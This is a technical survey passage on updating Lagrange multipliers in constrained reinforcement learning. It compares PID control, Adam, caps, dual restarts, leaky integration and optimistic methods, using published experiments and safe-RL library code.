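Sohrabi and colleagues test the multiplier updates by training classifiers under constraints. Their experiments have no agent or episodes, so they leave out much of the noise and delay of reinforcement learning.

The simplest νPI experiment trains a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin and has one constraint per training example. It used 70 flowers from the Iris dataset, giving 70 multipliers with unique optimal values. After tuning each method, only νPI reached these values, while gradient ascent, positive or negative momentum, and Adam did not. Every method that did not diverge still classified all the flowers correctly, so νPI's advantage was in meeting the constraints exactly. There was no measurement noise, and filtering did not help. νPI converged for the widest range of step sizes at ν = 0 and for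 none at ν = 0.9.

The image classification experiments pruned a ResNet-18 network on the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a separate limit on the share of active parameters in each of several layers. Violations are in percentage points, and a negative value means that a layer lost more parameters than its limit required. The main text gives the target for the best-known results as 30%, but the appendix shows that they belong to the 70% target.

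| Target | Method | Range of layer violations | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Gradient ascent | −27.8 to −5.2 | 84.1% |
| 70% | Resetting λ to zero | 0.0 to 1.2 | 85.3% |
| 70% | νPI | −1.7 to 0.1 | 86.2% |
| 10% | Gradient ascent | −10.0 to −6.1 | 49.6% |
| 10% | Resetting λ to zero | 0.0 to 1.6 | 73.1% |
| 10% | νPI | −1.9 to 0.9 | 42.8% |

One value of K_P worked for all layers, whereas gradient ascent overshot by very different amounts from layer to layer. At the 10% target, gradient ascent removed all the prunable parameters in at least one layer. νPI kept much closer to this target but had the lowest test accuracy of the three, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points over five seeds, so tracking the constraint well did not guarantee high accuracy. All of these runs used ν = 0, so they are evidence for proportional control, not filtering.

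Momentum had less effect in experiments than the theory suggests. With one limit of 30% for the whole network, Sohrabi and colleagues tried values of β from −0.9 to 0.9 and always ended between 13 and 17 points below the target. Only β = 0.9 was clearly worse than gradient ascent. Negative momentum did not help because, by the gain formula, it can supply a K_P of at most 0.0002 at their step size of 0.0008, while νPI needed about 14.

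The fairness task is their only test of filtering under noise. A network trained on census records had to give positive predictions at the same rate for ten groups defined by race and sex. With ν = 0, the multipliers were noisy and training was unstable. With ν = 0.99 and K_P = 5, training accuracy reached 92.4%, compared with 89% for gradient ascent, and the largest violation fell faster. Both methods finished with a largest violation of about 1.7%.

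This noise probably came from the network, which changed with every random batch of training data. It was not sampling error in the constraint, because the multiplier update measured the violation on the whole training set once per epoch. The filter reduced the immediate response to a violation from K_I + K_P = 5.03 to K_I + 0.01·K_P = 0.08. Its lag was 99 epochs, which was tolerable in this task but could be too long for an agent whose behaviour changes quickly.

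### Adam and the size of the violation

Many programs update λ with Adam, which keeps moving averages m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and changes λ by η·m/√v. The gradient for λ is the constraint violation, so a steady violation of any size gives m/√v = 1 and a step of η.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, describes Adam as the choice "for a smooth update" of λ. The library's example uses a learning rate of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25. If the first measured cost is 50, Adam raises λ by 0.035, the same amount as if the cost were 26. Plain gradient ascent at this rate would add 0.875 in the first case and 0.035 in the second. Under a steady violation, Adam needs about 29 updates to raise λ by 1, whether the cost exceeds the limit by 1 or by 100.

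When violations vary, Adam retains their relative sizes. Its update of v usually gives the old average a weight of 0.999, so v changes over about a thousand updates. The runs by Spoor and colleagues have 1,750 updates, so a memory of this length would cover more than half of training. Over shorter periods, Adam behaves like Polyak momentum with β = 0.9 and an integral gain of K_I = η/√v. This gain is small after large violations and grows as they shrink, so λ responds weakly to the most dangerous policies and strongly to noise near the limit.

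Adam's moving average of the gradient, m, also delays reversals in λ. If the cost has been 40 over the limit for a hundred updates and then drops to 10 below it, m stays positive for another 15 updates and λ keeps rising. Gradient ascent would lower λ on the first update after the drop.

Even so, Adam prevents one extreme measurement from moving λ far and reduces the effect of changing the units of cost. Multiplying the cost and its limit by k makes the spring in the earlier oscillator k² times as stiff under gradient ascent but only k times as stiff under Adam, because the growth of λ under Adam doesn't depend on the units.

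Sohrabi and colleagues tested eight Adam step sizes on the pruning task with a 50% target. The smallest, 0.00001, left the network 2 points above the target, and 0.00008 left it 7.3 points below. At step sizes of 0.001 and above, the final network was within 0.1 points of the target. But training accuracy fell from 97.2% at 0.001 to 90.5% at 0.08, while νPI reached 98.0%, so final constraint satisfaction would have been a poor guide to the best step size.

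### Evidence from reinforcement learning

In published experiments, it can be hard to tell which optimiser updated λ. The documentation in OmniSafe's source code gives the plain rule λ + η(J_C − d), but the code passes the gradient to whichever optimiser the user has named, so a study that reports gradient ascent may have used Adam. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states that it uses Adam, with the average cost of the episodes completed in each epoch.

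Spoor and colleagues compared OmniSafe's gradient ascent and PI updates on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten seeds. They list a learning rate of 0.035 for gradient ascent but don't name the optimiser for λ. Neither update was consistently better. Over the last 5% of training, gradient ascent exceeded the limit in four of the 16 comparisons, never by more than 3. PI control exceeded it in seven, including one where the average cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10.

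This is weak evidence against proportional control or smoothing. Both PI gains were 0.0001, so the proportional term contributed only as much as one update of the integral, and a moving average with ν = 0.95 delayed that contribution. The integral was also slow, because raising λ by 1 took a total net violation of 10,000, an average of 5.7 per update over the whole run. This slowness may explain some of the excess cost. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains.

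For robot control, *PPO-EAL* (2026) proposes "momentum regulation", a derivative-type correction to the multiplier update that penalises the rate of change of the cost. This is not momentum in Polyak's sense. The stated aim is to reduce temporary oscillations of λ without changing the solutions that training can converge to.

### Adjusting the step size during training

A fixed step size is hard to choose. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large one can lower reward and a small one can allow violations. *RedRFT* (2025), which fine-tunes language models by reinforcement learning, reports severe oscillation of λ when the step size is wrong. PID control does not always remove this sensitivity. In a task with several constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found relatively stable tracking only in a narrow range around K_I = 0.001. But each of its curves averages over the other two gains, which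 could hide a good combination.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the step size through its penalty factor ρ. When the constraint binds, the multiplier update is λ_{k+1} = λ_k + ρg, which rearranges to

g = (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/ρ.

The paper concludes that a larger ρ reduces the violation. The equation alone does not establish this, because a larger ρ can also make λ change more. What helps is that ρ is at the same time the weight of a quadratic penalty on the policy, so it acts as K_I and K_P together. In the one-variable model the damping ratio becomes

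ζ = (a + ρ)/(2√ρ).

With a = 0.2, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.2 lowers the damping ratio ζ from 1.05 to 0.45, and the cost begins to oscillate. ζ exceeds 1 again when ρ is above about 3.6. A schedule that increases ρ gradually may therefore pass through a period of stronger oscillation before the extra damping suppresses it.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes λ by solving a one-variable problem on a fixed batch of episodes, leaving the policy's update rule unchanged. The problem includes a regularisation term, which is essential because the Lagrangian is linear in λ. Without it, the solution would be an infinite multiplier for a batch over the limit and zero for a batch under it. The regularisation strength therefore partly replaces the step size in determining how far λ moves in response to a noisy batch.

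## Windup, clipping and over-conservative collapse

Filters and smaller steps make λ change more slowly, but they do not bound it. If the cost stays over the limit for long enough, λ climbs far above λ* and then takes a long time to come back down, which control engineers call windup.

Suppose the wheeled robot has a cost limit of 25, but its cost stays at 60 for the first 100 iterations because it hasn't yet learned to steer. With K_I = 0.01, λ rises by 0.35 per iteration and reaches 35. The robot then learns to avoid hazards, and its cost drops to 5. Now λ falls by only 0.2 per iteration, so if λ* is 1, λ takes 170 iterations to come back down to it.

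Windup lasts longer than its cause because the cost can exceed the limit by any amount but cannot fall below zero. With a limit of 25, λ can therefore fall by at most 0.25 per iteration. With a tighter limit of 5, λ falls by only 0.05 per iteration, even if the robot never touches a hazard.

In the rescaled objective, a multiplier of 35 gives reward 2.8% of the weight. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* also divides by 1 + λ in its version of PPO, so these percentages apply to many published runs. The weight on reward stays below 10% for 130 of the 170 iterations.

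Updating λ with Adam lowers the peak of the windup more than it shortens the windup. With the learning rate of 0.035 from the SafePO example, Adam's usual settings and the same costs as above, λ would reach 3.5 after 100 updates, rise slightly for another nine, and return to 1 at about the 130th update after the drop. But reward would keep at least a fifth of the weight throughout.

### Over-conservative collapse

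A robot that stands still outside the hazards has zero cost, and while λ is very high, this is close to the best policy available. Three things can then keep the robot there.

A motionless robot reaches no goals, and PPO learns only from recent episodes, so the training batches contain no examples of the behaviour that earns reward, whatever weight reward has in the objective. PPO also explores by adding randomness to the robot's actions. At λ = 35, random movement near a hazard is heavily penalised, so training favours less randomness, and the robot becomes less likely to reach a goal by chance. Errors in the cost estimates also obscure differences in reward, because at λ = 35 an error of 0.1 in the estimated cost of an action matters as much as a difference of 3.5 in its estimated reward.

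None of this reverses when λ returns to 1. If the robot is still not moving, λ keeps falling and reaches zero a few iterations later. The robot then trains on reward alone, and if it starts moving again, nothing discourages it from driving through hazards until a new violation raises λ again.

Some published results look like this collapse. In the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, the four-legged robot on DoggoGoal1 ended with zero cost and 5% of the unconstrained agent's reward when PPO used a learned multiplier, and with zero cost and no reward when the multiplier was under PID control. Much more reward was possible within the cost limit, since Constrained Policy Optimization reached 30% of the unconstrained reward at half the permitted cost.

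But windup may not be the cause. PCPO, a projection-based method that does not accumulate a multiplier, also finished that task with zero reward and zero cost. Doggo may be hard to train under any constraint. Diagnosing the cause would require the history of λ, but the results table gives only final performance.

Low return at low cost can also be the best a policy can do under a tight limit. On a button-pressing task, Spoor and colleagues found that gradient ascent on λ gave a return of 0.47 at a limit of 10, compared with 5.59 at a limit of 25. The low return looks like collapse, but the best fixed multiplier returned only 0.28 at the limit of 10. Since a fixed multiplier cannot wind up, the tight limit may explain the low return. The return lost by staying well below the limit also varies by task. On a circle-running task with a limit of 25, the best fixed multiplier gave a return of 45.2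 at a cost of 4.75, close to the return of 46.1 that PID control achieved at a cost of 23.4.

The clearest link between an accumulated multiplier and collapse comes from pruning experiments by Sohrabi and colleagues, in which gradient ascent left at least one layer with no prunable parameters. They attribute the overshoot to the multiplier growing too large. Pruning involves no hazards, but as in reinforcement learning, a long early violation builds up a penalty that persists after the violation ends.

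### Limits that no policy can meet

A multiplier can also keep growing because the constraint is infeasible, which is different from windup. If the lowest cost any policy can achieve is 28 and the limit is 25, the violation is always at least 3. With K_I = 0.01, λ then rises by at least 0.03 per iteration, and no finite λ* exists. Windup ends once the policy learns to meet the limit, but here no policy can meet it, so λ keeps growing even as the policy gets closer to minimising cost alone.

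A designer can check whether a limit is feasible by training an agent only to minimize cost. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* points out that this is an ordinary unconstrained problem. The limit is feasible if the agent's cost falls below it. If the cost stays above the limit, the result is inconclusive, because training may have failed. For a robot that can wait outside the hazards without incurring cost, any positive limit is feasible.

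### How high λ needs to go

The most direct remedy is to cap the multiplier at an upper limit, λ_max. With a cap of 5, the robot's multiplier stops rising after 15 iterations. Once the cost has dropped to 5, the multiplier takes 20 iterations to return to 1, compared with 170 without the cap. The cap also keeps the reward's share of the total weight from falling below one sixth.

A cap has to be above λ*, which the designer doesn't know. Theory supplies an upper bound on λ* if some policy π̄ meets the limit with room to spare, a requirement called the Slater condition. Let ξ be the slack, so that the cost of π̄ is at least ξ below d. The optimal policy π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, so

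J(π̄) + λ*ξ ≤ L(π̄, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) = J(π*).

The equality at the end holds because either λ* is zero or the cost of π* is exactly d. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J(π*) − J(π̄))/ξ.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and therefore

λ* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ).

With γ = 0.99 and a slack of ξ = 10 in discounted cost, λ* is at most 10. The regularised method in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* projects λ onto the interval from zero to this bound at every update. The bound grows to infinity as ξ approaches zero, so it is of little use when the constraint is barely feasible.

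The version with the two returns is more useful in practice. J(π*) is unknown before training, but it can't exceed the best unconstrained return. In the model with one cost and one multiplier, the unconstrained robot has a return of 90, and a robot that stands still has a return of 0 and a slack of 25, so the bound is 90/25, or 3.6. A moderately cautious policy with a cost of 20 and a return of 80 gives a tighter bound of (90 − 80)/5, or 2, compared with the true λ* of 1. Since a trained agent may fall short of the best unconstrained return, a sensible cap would include some margin.

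Setting the cap below λ* causes a permanent violation. The model's cost settles where the marginal reward equals the cap, at

u = (λ* − λ_max)/a

above the limit. With a = 0.2, a cap of 0.8 leaves the cost 1 over the limit for good. The less curvature the task has, the worse this gets. In the two-state example, where λ* is also 1, any cap below 1 makes the costly action the best choice at every step, and the cost is twice the limit. Even a cap of exactly 1 is too low there, because every policy then ties.

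Because λ* can rise during training, a cap that was high enough at the start may become too low. If the multiplier stays at its cap while the violation continues, the cap may be below λ*, the limit may be infeasible, or the policy may not have learned enough yet.

### Limits inside a PID controller

In a PID controller, a cap can apply to the integral term or to the final λ, and the choice strongly affects how quickly λ falls after the cost drops. If the designer caps only the final λ at 5, the integral term still climbs to 35 and must fall back to 5 before λ changes. The table compares the two choices for the robot, with no proportional or derivative term and a cost that stays at 5 after the drop.

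| Iterations after the drop | λ with no cap | λ with a cap of 5 on the output | λ with a cap of 5 on the integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 170 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An output cap makes the excessive penalty milder but no shorter.

The integral can also wind up below zero. If a robot barely moves at first and its cost stays at 5 for 100 iterations, an integral with no lower bound falls to −20. Projecting only the output would keep the multiplier at zero but leave the integral negative. A later violation of 35 would then need 57 iterations to bring the integral back to zero before it could contribute to the penalty. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by projecting the integral as well.

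OmniSafe follows them in keeping the integral at or above zero, but its PID code caps the integral at 1 only if the user turns on an option called diff_norm, which also caps λ at 1. If diff_norm is off, the integral has no upper limit, and λ has one only if another option, sum_norm, is also off. That limit is penalty_max, which has no default in the class and comes from the user's configuration.

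For the ordinary multiplier, OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* lists an optional upper bound that defaults to None, so λ can grow indefinitely unless the user sets one. If they do, OmniSafe clamps λ after each optimiser step, which prevents windup under plain gradient ascent. With Adam, the clamp doesn't affect the optimiser's moving averages. After 100 iterations at a cost of 60, these averages would hold λ at its cap for another nine updates.

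Control engineering offers two methods that are more refined, but OmniSafe's PID code implements neither. Conditional integration stops the integral from growing while λ is at its cap and the violation is positive. For the plain multiplier, this is almost the same as a cap. It does more in a PI controller, because the proportional term counts towards the cap. With K_P = 0.05, a violation of 35 contributes 1.75, so the integral term stops at 3.5. When the cost drops to 5, the proportional term becomes −1, and λ falls to 1 in only eight iterations.

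Back-calculation lets the integral exceed the cap but pulls it back in proportion to the excess:

I ← I + K_I·g + K_b(λ_max − I) whenever I is above λ_max.

Here I is the integral term in units of λ, and K_b sets the strength of the pull. With K_b = 0.5 and a steady violation of 35, the integral settles 0.7 above the cap of 5, and λ returns to 1 after 22 iterations. A hard cap is slightly faster and has no extra parameter. Back-calculation is more useful if the designer lowers the cap during training, because it lowers the integral gradually and so avoids a sudden change in the objective.

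Even without a cap, a strong proportional term shortens windup. At K_P = 1, the term subtracts 20 from λ when the cost is 5, so λ immediately drops from far above 35 to about 15 and reaches 1 after 70 iterations.

### A cap chosen by experiment

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* chooses its caps without using the theoretical bound. Its agent is a neural network that adapts to a new task by reading the record of its earlier episodes, with no change to its weights. A second output predicts the immediate cost of each action, and λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. After every episode, λ changes by

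η(cost − budget)/B_max,

where η is the step size, B_max is the largest budget in the environment, and a projection keeps the result between 0 and λ_max.

To choose λ_max, the experimenters tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. They took the largest value up to which the final return stayed above 75% of the return with no penalty. This gave the following caps:

| Environment | Task | Cap, λ_max |
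|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | Find a hidden goal on a grid | 1 |
| PointGoal | Steer a point robot to a hidden goal | 30 |
| CarGoal | Steer a car to a hidden goal | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | Run under a hidden speed limit | 10 |
| Ant | Run under a hidden speed limit | 30 |

On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at 0.25 to 0.46 of its cap. The peak came around the tenth episode in DarkRoom and within the first three elsewhere. The caps therefore seem not to have limited λ in most deployments, although λ could have reached its cap in individual deployments without the average doing so.

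This rule limits over-conservatism directly, because the agent keeps most of its return even at the cap. But it doesn't guarantee that the cap is above the multiplier the budget requires. If an environment needed a penalty that halved the agent's return, the rule would still cap the multiplier at the 75% mark, and the violations would continue. The theoretical bound always leaves room for λ*, but it can allow a multiplier high enough to stop the agent from doing anything useful.

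The multiplier reduced the violation rate on new tasks in all five environments compared with the same agent at λ = 0. In Ant, the violation rate fell from 21% to 18%, but the average excess over the budget rose from 1.56 to 2.23.

These results provide little evidence about windup during training. The step size η equals λ_max, so an episode that exceeds its budget by half of B_max moves λ by half its range, and a few episodes can raise it or bring it back down. λ also restarts at zero in every deployment, which lasts between 10 and 50 episodes. The weights never change, so temporary over-caution cannot damage what the agent has learned.

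### Warm starts and resets

A warm start begins training with λ near its expected final value. Less violation is then needed for λ to reach λ*, but λ can still wind up while the robot cannot yet respond to the penalty. In the running example, starting λ at 1 instead of 0 raises its peak from 35 to 36. Holding λ at 1 for the first 100 iterations would prevent the windup, because λ would not accumulate violations that the robot could not yet avoid. However, it would also leave violations uncorrected during those iterations if 1 were too low.

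The common libraries start the multiplier near zero. The SafePO example uses 0.001, and OmniSafe only ensures that the starting value is at least 0.00001.

Another remedy is the dual restart, which Gallego-Posada and others proposed in 2022 and Sohrabi and colleagues also describe. It sets λ back to zero as soon as the cost is strictly below the limit. In game terms, zero is the multiplier's best response to a safe policy. The robot's multiplier would drop from 35 to 0 in the first iteration after the robot's cost fell to 5. Restarts worked well in the pruning experiments, where the program could compute the constraint exactly.

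Sohrabi and colleagues argue that dual restarts are unsuitable in general because they depend on knowing exactly whether the constraint holds. Sampling noise can make a violated constraint look satisfied, rounding errors can do the same for one exactly at its limit, and a policy may satisfy the constraint only briefly. In their support vector machine experiment, some constraints were exactly at their limits at the solution, and restarts kept disturbing the multipliers that should have stayed positive.

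Sampling noise is the most serious of these problems for reinforcement learning. When the robot's true cost is exactly 25, about half of all batches have a measured cost below 25, and each of them resets λ. Suppose a batch average has a typical error of 6.7, as in the earlier example with 20 episodes. In the one-variable model with K_I = 0.01, and with a policy that responds so slowly that only the average penalty affects it, λ averages about 0.2 and the cost settles about 4 above the limit. With no penalty it would settle 5 above, so the resets remove most of the penalty's effect.

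Waiting for ten safe batches in a row would make accidental resets much rarer. For a robot exactly at the limit, the chance that any given ten batches all look safe is about 1 in 1,000. But if the limit binds at the optimum, even a justified reset leads to further constraint violation. By the net-violation identity, raising λ from 0 to 1 at K_I = 0.01 takes a net violation of 100. Resetting λ to a reasonable guess of λ* instead of 0 would avoid most of that violation.

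### Leaky integration

A leaky integrator gradually forgets old violations instead of discarding them at once. At each update it removes a small share ℓ of λ:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ℓ)λ + K_I·g).

A steady violation can now raise λ only to K_I·g/ℓ, where growth and leakage balance. With ℓ = 0.05, the robot's violation of 35 raises λ to 7 instead of 35, and λ returns to 1 within 16 iterations of the drop in cost. The leak does not require an estimate of λ*, and it adds damping because it is the same as the quadratic penalty on λ from the discussion of GANs. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* combines such a penalty with its cap on λ.

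The drawback, as with that penalty, is that the cost stays permanently above the limit, here by ℓλ/K_I. If the task has little curvature, λ must settle near λ* = 1, and the excess is about 5. In the one-variable model with a = 0.2, the robot's diminishing reward also helps limit the cost, so the excess is 2.5. A designer could remove this bias by aiming for a cost of 20 instead of 25, but the right correction, ℓλ*/K_I, again depends on λ*.

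The weighted-average PID controller in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* has a similar bias, because it replaces the running total with the moving average I + w(g − I). Once the cost is steady, I equals g and the derivative term is zero, so

λ = K_P·g + K_I·g, and therefore g = λ/(K_P + K_I).

Without curvature, λ has to equal λ*, and the steady violation is λ*/(K_P + K_I). For λ* = 1 and K_I = 0.01, this is 16.7 at K_P = 0.05 and about 1 at K_P = 1. With curvature, it falls to λ*/(a + K_P + K_I), which in the model is 3.8 and 0.8 respectively. The weight w affects only how fast the controller reaches the steady violation. But windup nearly disappears, because the integral cannot exceed the largest violation. In the running example, the integral would contribute at most 0.35 to λ.

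The paper's printed algorithm doesn't match its equation for the moving average. The algorithm adds only the positive part of w(g − I), so the integral can rise but never fall, which would turn temporary windup into a permanent penalty. With K_I = 0.1 and K_P = 0.05, a long early violation of 35 would leave a constant contribution of 3.5, and the model's cost would settle 10 below the limit. Anyone who implements the method should use the equation.

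The paper compares three controllers on CarGoal1 with a limit of 25. Proportional control alone left a steady error and earned little reward. Ordinary PID control often violated the constraint and earned erratic reward. The weighted average met the constraint and earned good reward. The last result is surprising because, at steady state, the weighted average behaves like proportional control with a gain of K_P + K_I, so it should also leave a steady error unless K_I is much larger than K_P.

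Other parts of the agent may have hidden the bias. The agent samples several candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. Raising the number of candidates from one to ten reduced violations during training from 109 to 60 without the paper's cautious cost estimates, and adding those estimates reduced them to 20. With both measures in place, the agent may need only a small λ, and the steady violation shrinks in proportion to λ.

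## Optimistic and extragradient updates

The extragradient and optimistic methods, both from game theory, counter the tendency of the policy and the multiplier to circle the saddle point. They change the gradient used in the updates, normally for the policy as well as the multiplier. Capping λ does not stop the circling, and a leak stops it only by letting the cost settle above the limit, a bias that these two methods avoid. Galina Korpelevich published the extragradient method in 1976, and L. D. Popov published an early form of the optimistic method in 1980.

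### Stepping with a later gradient

In the game xy, where simultaneous plain steps spiral outward, the extragradient method takes a trial step first,

x̂ = x − ηy, ŷ = y + ηx,

and then returns to the starting point and uses the gradient from the trial point:

x ← x − ηŷ, y ← y + ηx̂.

Substituting the first line into the second gives

x ← x − ηy − η²x, y ← y + ηx − η²y.

The new terms, −η²x and −η²y, move the pair directly towards the saddle point. Each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, so the method converges on this game for any η below 1.

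The optimistic method gets a similar pull without a trial step. It uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the gradient was 3 at the last update and is 2 now, the method steps as if it were 1, which is the next value if the change continues at the same rate. (The name refers to reliance on this forecast. It has nothing to do with optimism in exploration, where an agent assumes that untried actions are good.)

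With η = 0.1, 100 extragradient updates reduce the distance from the saddle point to 0.61 of its starting value. The optimistic method does the same over its first 100 steps, the first of which is a plain step because there is no earlier gradient. Over any later 100 steps, it reduces the distance to 0.60 of what it was at the start of those steps.

Popov's form keeps the trial step but computes it using the gradient saved from the previous trial point. Without a projection, its trial points follow the optimistic rule exactly, but the two can differ when λ reaches zero. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried Popov's form on their two-state problem, and it converged.

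### The price of a second gradient

The extragradient method needs two gradients per update. In the game xy the second one takes almost no computation, but in reinforcement learning the agent may have to collect a second batch of episodes with the trial policy to measure its cost. At 20,000 steps per batch, the batch size Spoor and colleagues used, 100 extragradient updates would then take 4 million steps instead of 2 million. The trial policies would also run on the real equipment, so their violations would count too. The optimistic method could make 200 updates with the same 200 batches. In the game xy, 200 optimistic updates reduce the distance to 0.37, while 100 extragradient updates reduce it to 0.61.

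A designer could estimate the trial policy's cost by reweighting the first batch, but this estimate becomes less reliable as the trial policy differs more from the policy that collected the data. The optimistic method needs no extra episodes and only has to store the previous gradient or the quantities used to compute it.

Optimism makes each gradient noisier. If successive cost estimates have independent errors of typical size 6.7, twice the latest estimate minus the previous one has a typical error of 15. The multiplier is affected less than this suggests, because most of the extra errors cancel when these forecasts are summed. The extra error left in the multiplier at any time is K_I times the error in the latest estimate.

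### Optimism for both players

Moskovitz and colleagues apply the optimistic step to CMDPs in a method called ReLOAD. For the multiplier, the update is

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + K_I(2J_{C,k} − J_{C,k−1} − d)).

Suppose the wheeled robot's cost falls from 40 to 35, with a limit of 25 and K_I = 0.01. The forecast cost is 30, so λ rises by 0.05, whereas gradient ascent would raise it by 0.10. Since the bracket equals g_k + (g_k − g_{k−1}), the update is PI control with K_P = K_I.

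The policy's update uses the same kind of forecast. Let q_k(s, a) be the expected future reward minus λ times the expected future cost after action a in state s. With a table of action probabilities, the update is

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp(η_p(2q_k(s, a) − q_{k−1}(s, a))),

where η_p is the policy's step size. An action whose penalised value is falling loses probability sooner than it would under the plain update.

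This step is harder with a neural network because each batch contains different states and actions, so subtracting the gradient saved from the last batch does not measure how the values have changed. ReLOAD therefore stores a copy of the previous value network and evaluates the old and new networks on the same samples. It also needs a trust region, a penalty on how far the policy moves in one update. Many policy optimisation algorithms already have one, but IMPALA, a distributed algorithm used in some of the experiments, does not, so Moskovitz and colleagues added it.

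They prove that the current occupancy measure and multiplier converge to a saddle point for any step size below 1/2. The general limit is 1/(2L), where L measures how strongly each player's gradient depends on the other player, and the proof sets L to 1. With one constraint and ordinary Euclidean steps, L is the length of the cost vector, so larger costs lower the limit. The theorem gives no convergence rate for a CMDP, because their rate result requires curvature that the linear Lagrangian lacks.

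The guarantee does not extend to neural policies, because return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the action probabilities or the network's weights. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their analysis.

The theorem is compatible with the scalarization fallacy because the policy and λ approach the saddle point together. As λ settles at λ*, the policy trains on an almost fixed reward, for which unsafe policies may be just as good. But if the policy drifts towards one of them, the constraint violation changes λ, which pushes the policy back.

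### Small problems and an easy benchmark

On the two-state problem, ReLOAD converged when the policy was a table of action probabilities. With a small neural network, it damped the oscillations but left some noise. Removing the trust region prevented convergence. Applying the optimistic step directly to the network's weights, using the gradient saved from the last batch, worked almost as well as ReLOAD. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to the problem's small size, since successive batches are nearly alike when there are only two states. They also found that the final distance from the saddle point increased sharply with the error in the value estimates.

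In the ball-catching game, each step in the three leftmost columns had a cost of 0.2 and the limit was 1.0, so an agent could take about five such steps. The ReLOAD agent waited on the right until the last moment, then moved left to catch the ball and stayed within the limit, whereas the plain agent swung between two extremes.

Moskovitz and colleagues next tested ReLOAD on the Real-World RL suite, the constrained control tasks whose limits earlier researchers had chosen to avoid oscillation. They used three tasks with twelve settings each and eight seeds. The table compares ReLOAD with a learned multiplier at the hardest and easiest setting of each task. Weighted reward is the task reward minus an estimate of λ* times the violation.

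| Task | Setting | Learned multiplier: weighted reward | Learned multiplier: violation | ReLOAD: weighted reward | ReLOAD: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Hardest | 269 | 17 | 367 | 157 |
| Walker | Easiest | 980 | 1 | 926 | 20 |
| Cartpole | Hardest | 279 | 124 | 876 | 80 |
| Cartpole | Easiest | 859 | 0.4 | 868 | 77 |
| Quadruped | Hardest | −158 | 453 | 652 | 6 |
| Quadruped | Easiest | 999 | 0 | 998 | 11 |

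ReLOAD's clearest success was in the hardest Quadruped setting, where it nearly met the limit. The learned multiplier and MetaL, which learns the multiplier's step size during training, both missed it by 453. At the easiest settings, however, ReLOAD violated the constraint more than the learned multiplier on all three tasks.

These differences cannot be attributed to optimism alone, because the learned multiplier and MetaL trained their policies with the D4PG algorithm, while ReLOAD used DMPO. On a separate set of easier settings, ReLOAD outperformed a plain multiplier that also used DMPO.

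### Tasks selected for oscillation

The limits in that suite avoid oscillation, so Moskovitz and colleagues assembled the Oscillating Control Suite, five combinations of task and constraint that made standard agents oscillate. This makes it a suitable stress test for damping, but it cannot show how often oscillation is a problem in ordinary tasks.

The baselines included a plain learned multiplier, PID control, the optimistic step applied directly to the network's weights, and a fixed multiplier equal to the average that the plain agents had learned. The results are means over eight seeds at the end of training:

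| Task (constraint) | Measure | Plain | PID | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (height) | Task reward | 361 | 463 | 592 |
| | Violation | 5.5 | 49 | 39 |
| | Weighted reward | 355 | 408 | 549 |
| Reacher (velocity) | Task reward | 450 | 440 | 962 |
| | Violation | 117 | 98 | 210 |
| | Weighted reward | 437 | 429 | 938 |
| Walker (velocity) | Task reward | 441 | 544 | 569 |
| | Violation | 151 | 150 | 153 |
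| | Weighted reward | 196 | 300 | 321 |
| Quadruped (torque) | Task reward | 567 | 655 | 768 |
| | Violation | 558 | 603 | 615 |
| | Weighted reward | −255 | −232 | −137 |
| Humanoid (height) | Task reward | 686 | 538 | 650 |
| | Violation | 577 | 484 | 521 |
| | Weighted reward | 93 | 40 | 114 |

ReLOAD had the highest weighted reward on every task, including when compared with the two baselines not shown. Its lead is clear on Reacher and on Walker with the height constraint, but on the other three tasks it is small compared with the spread between seeds. For instance, on Walker with the velocity constraint, ReLOAD led PID by 21, while the standard error of ReLOAD's weighted reward was 49.

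However, ReLOAD's final constraint violation was higher than the plain multiplier's on four of the five tasks, though the difference was negligible on Walker with the velocity constraint. On Quadruped and Humanoid, every agent with a learned multiplier exceeded the limit by several hundred.

Weighted reward can hide such violations. In the two-state problem, a policy that always takes the costly action has a reward of 1 and a violation of 0.5, so with λ* = 1 its weighted reward is 0.5. The correct policy has a reward of 0.5 and no violation, so it gets the same score. An agent that never takes the costly action scores 0. The measure therefore penalises only the half of the cycle in which the agent is too cautious. On Reacher, a unit of violation subtracted only about 0.11 from the score, so ReLOAD could violate the constraint far more than the plain agent and still score twice as high.

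Individual training curves are better evidence of damping. The curves published by Moskovitz and colleagues oscillate much less with ReLOAD than with the plain multiplier on all five tasks. The paper does not report cumulative constraint violation, so it is unclear how much harm the damping prevented during training.

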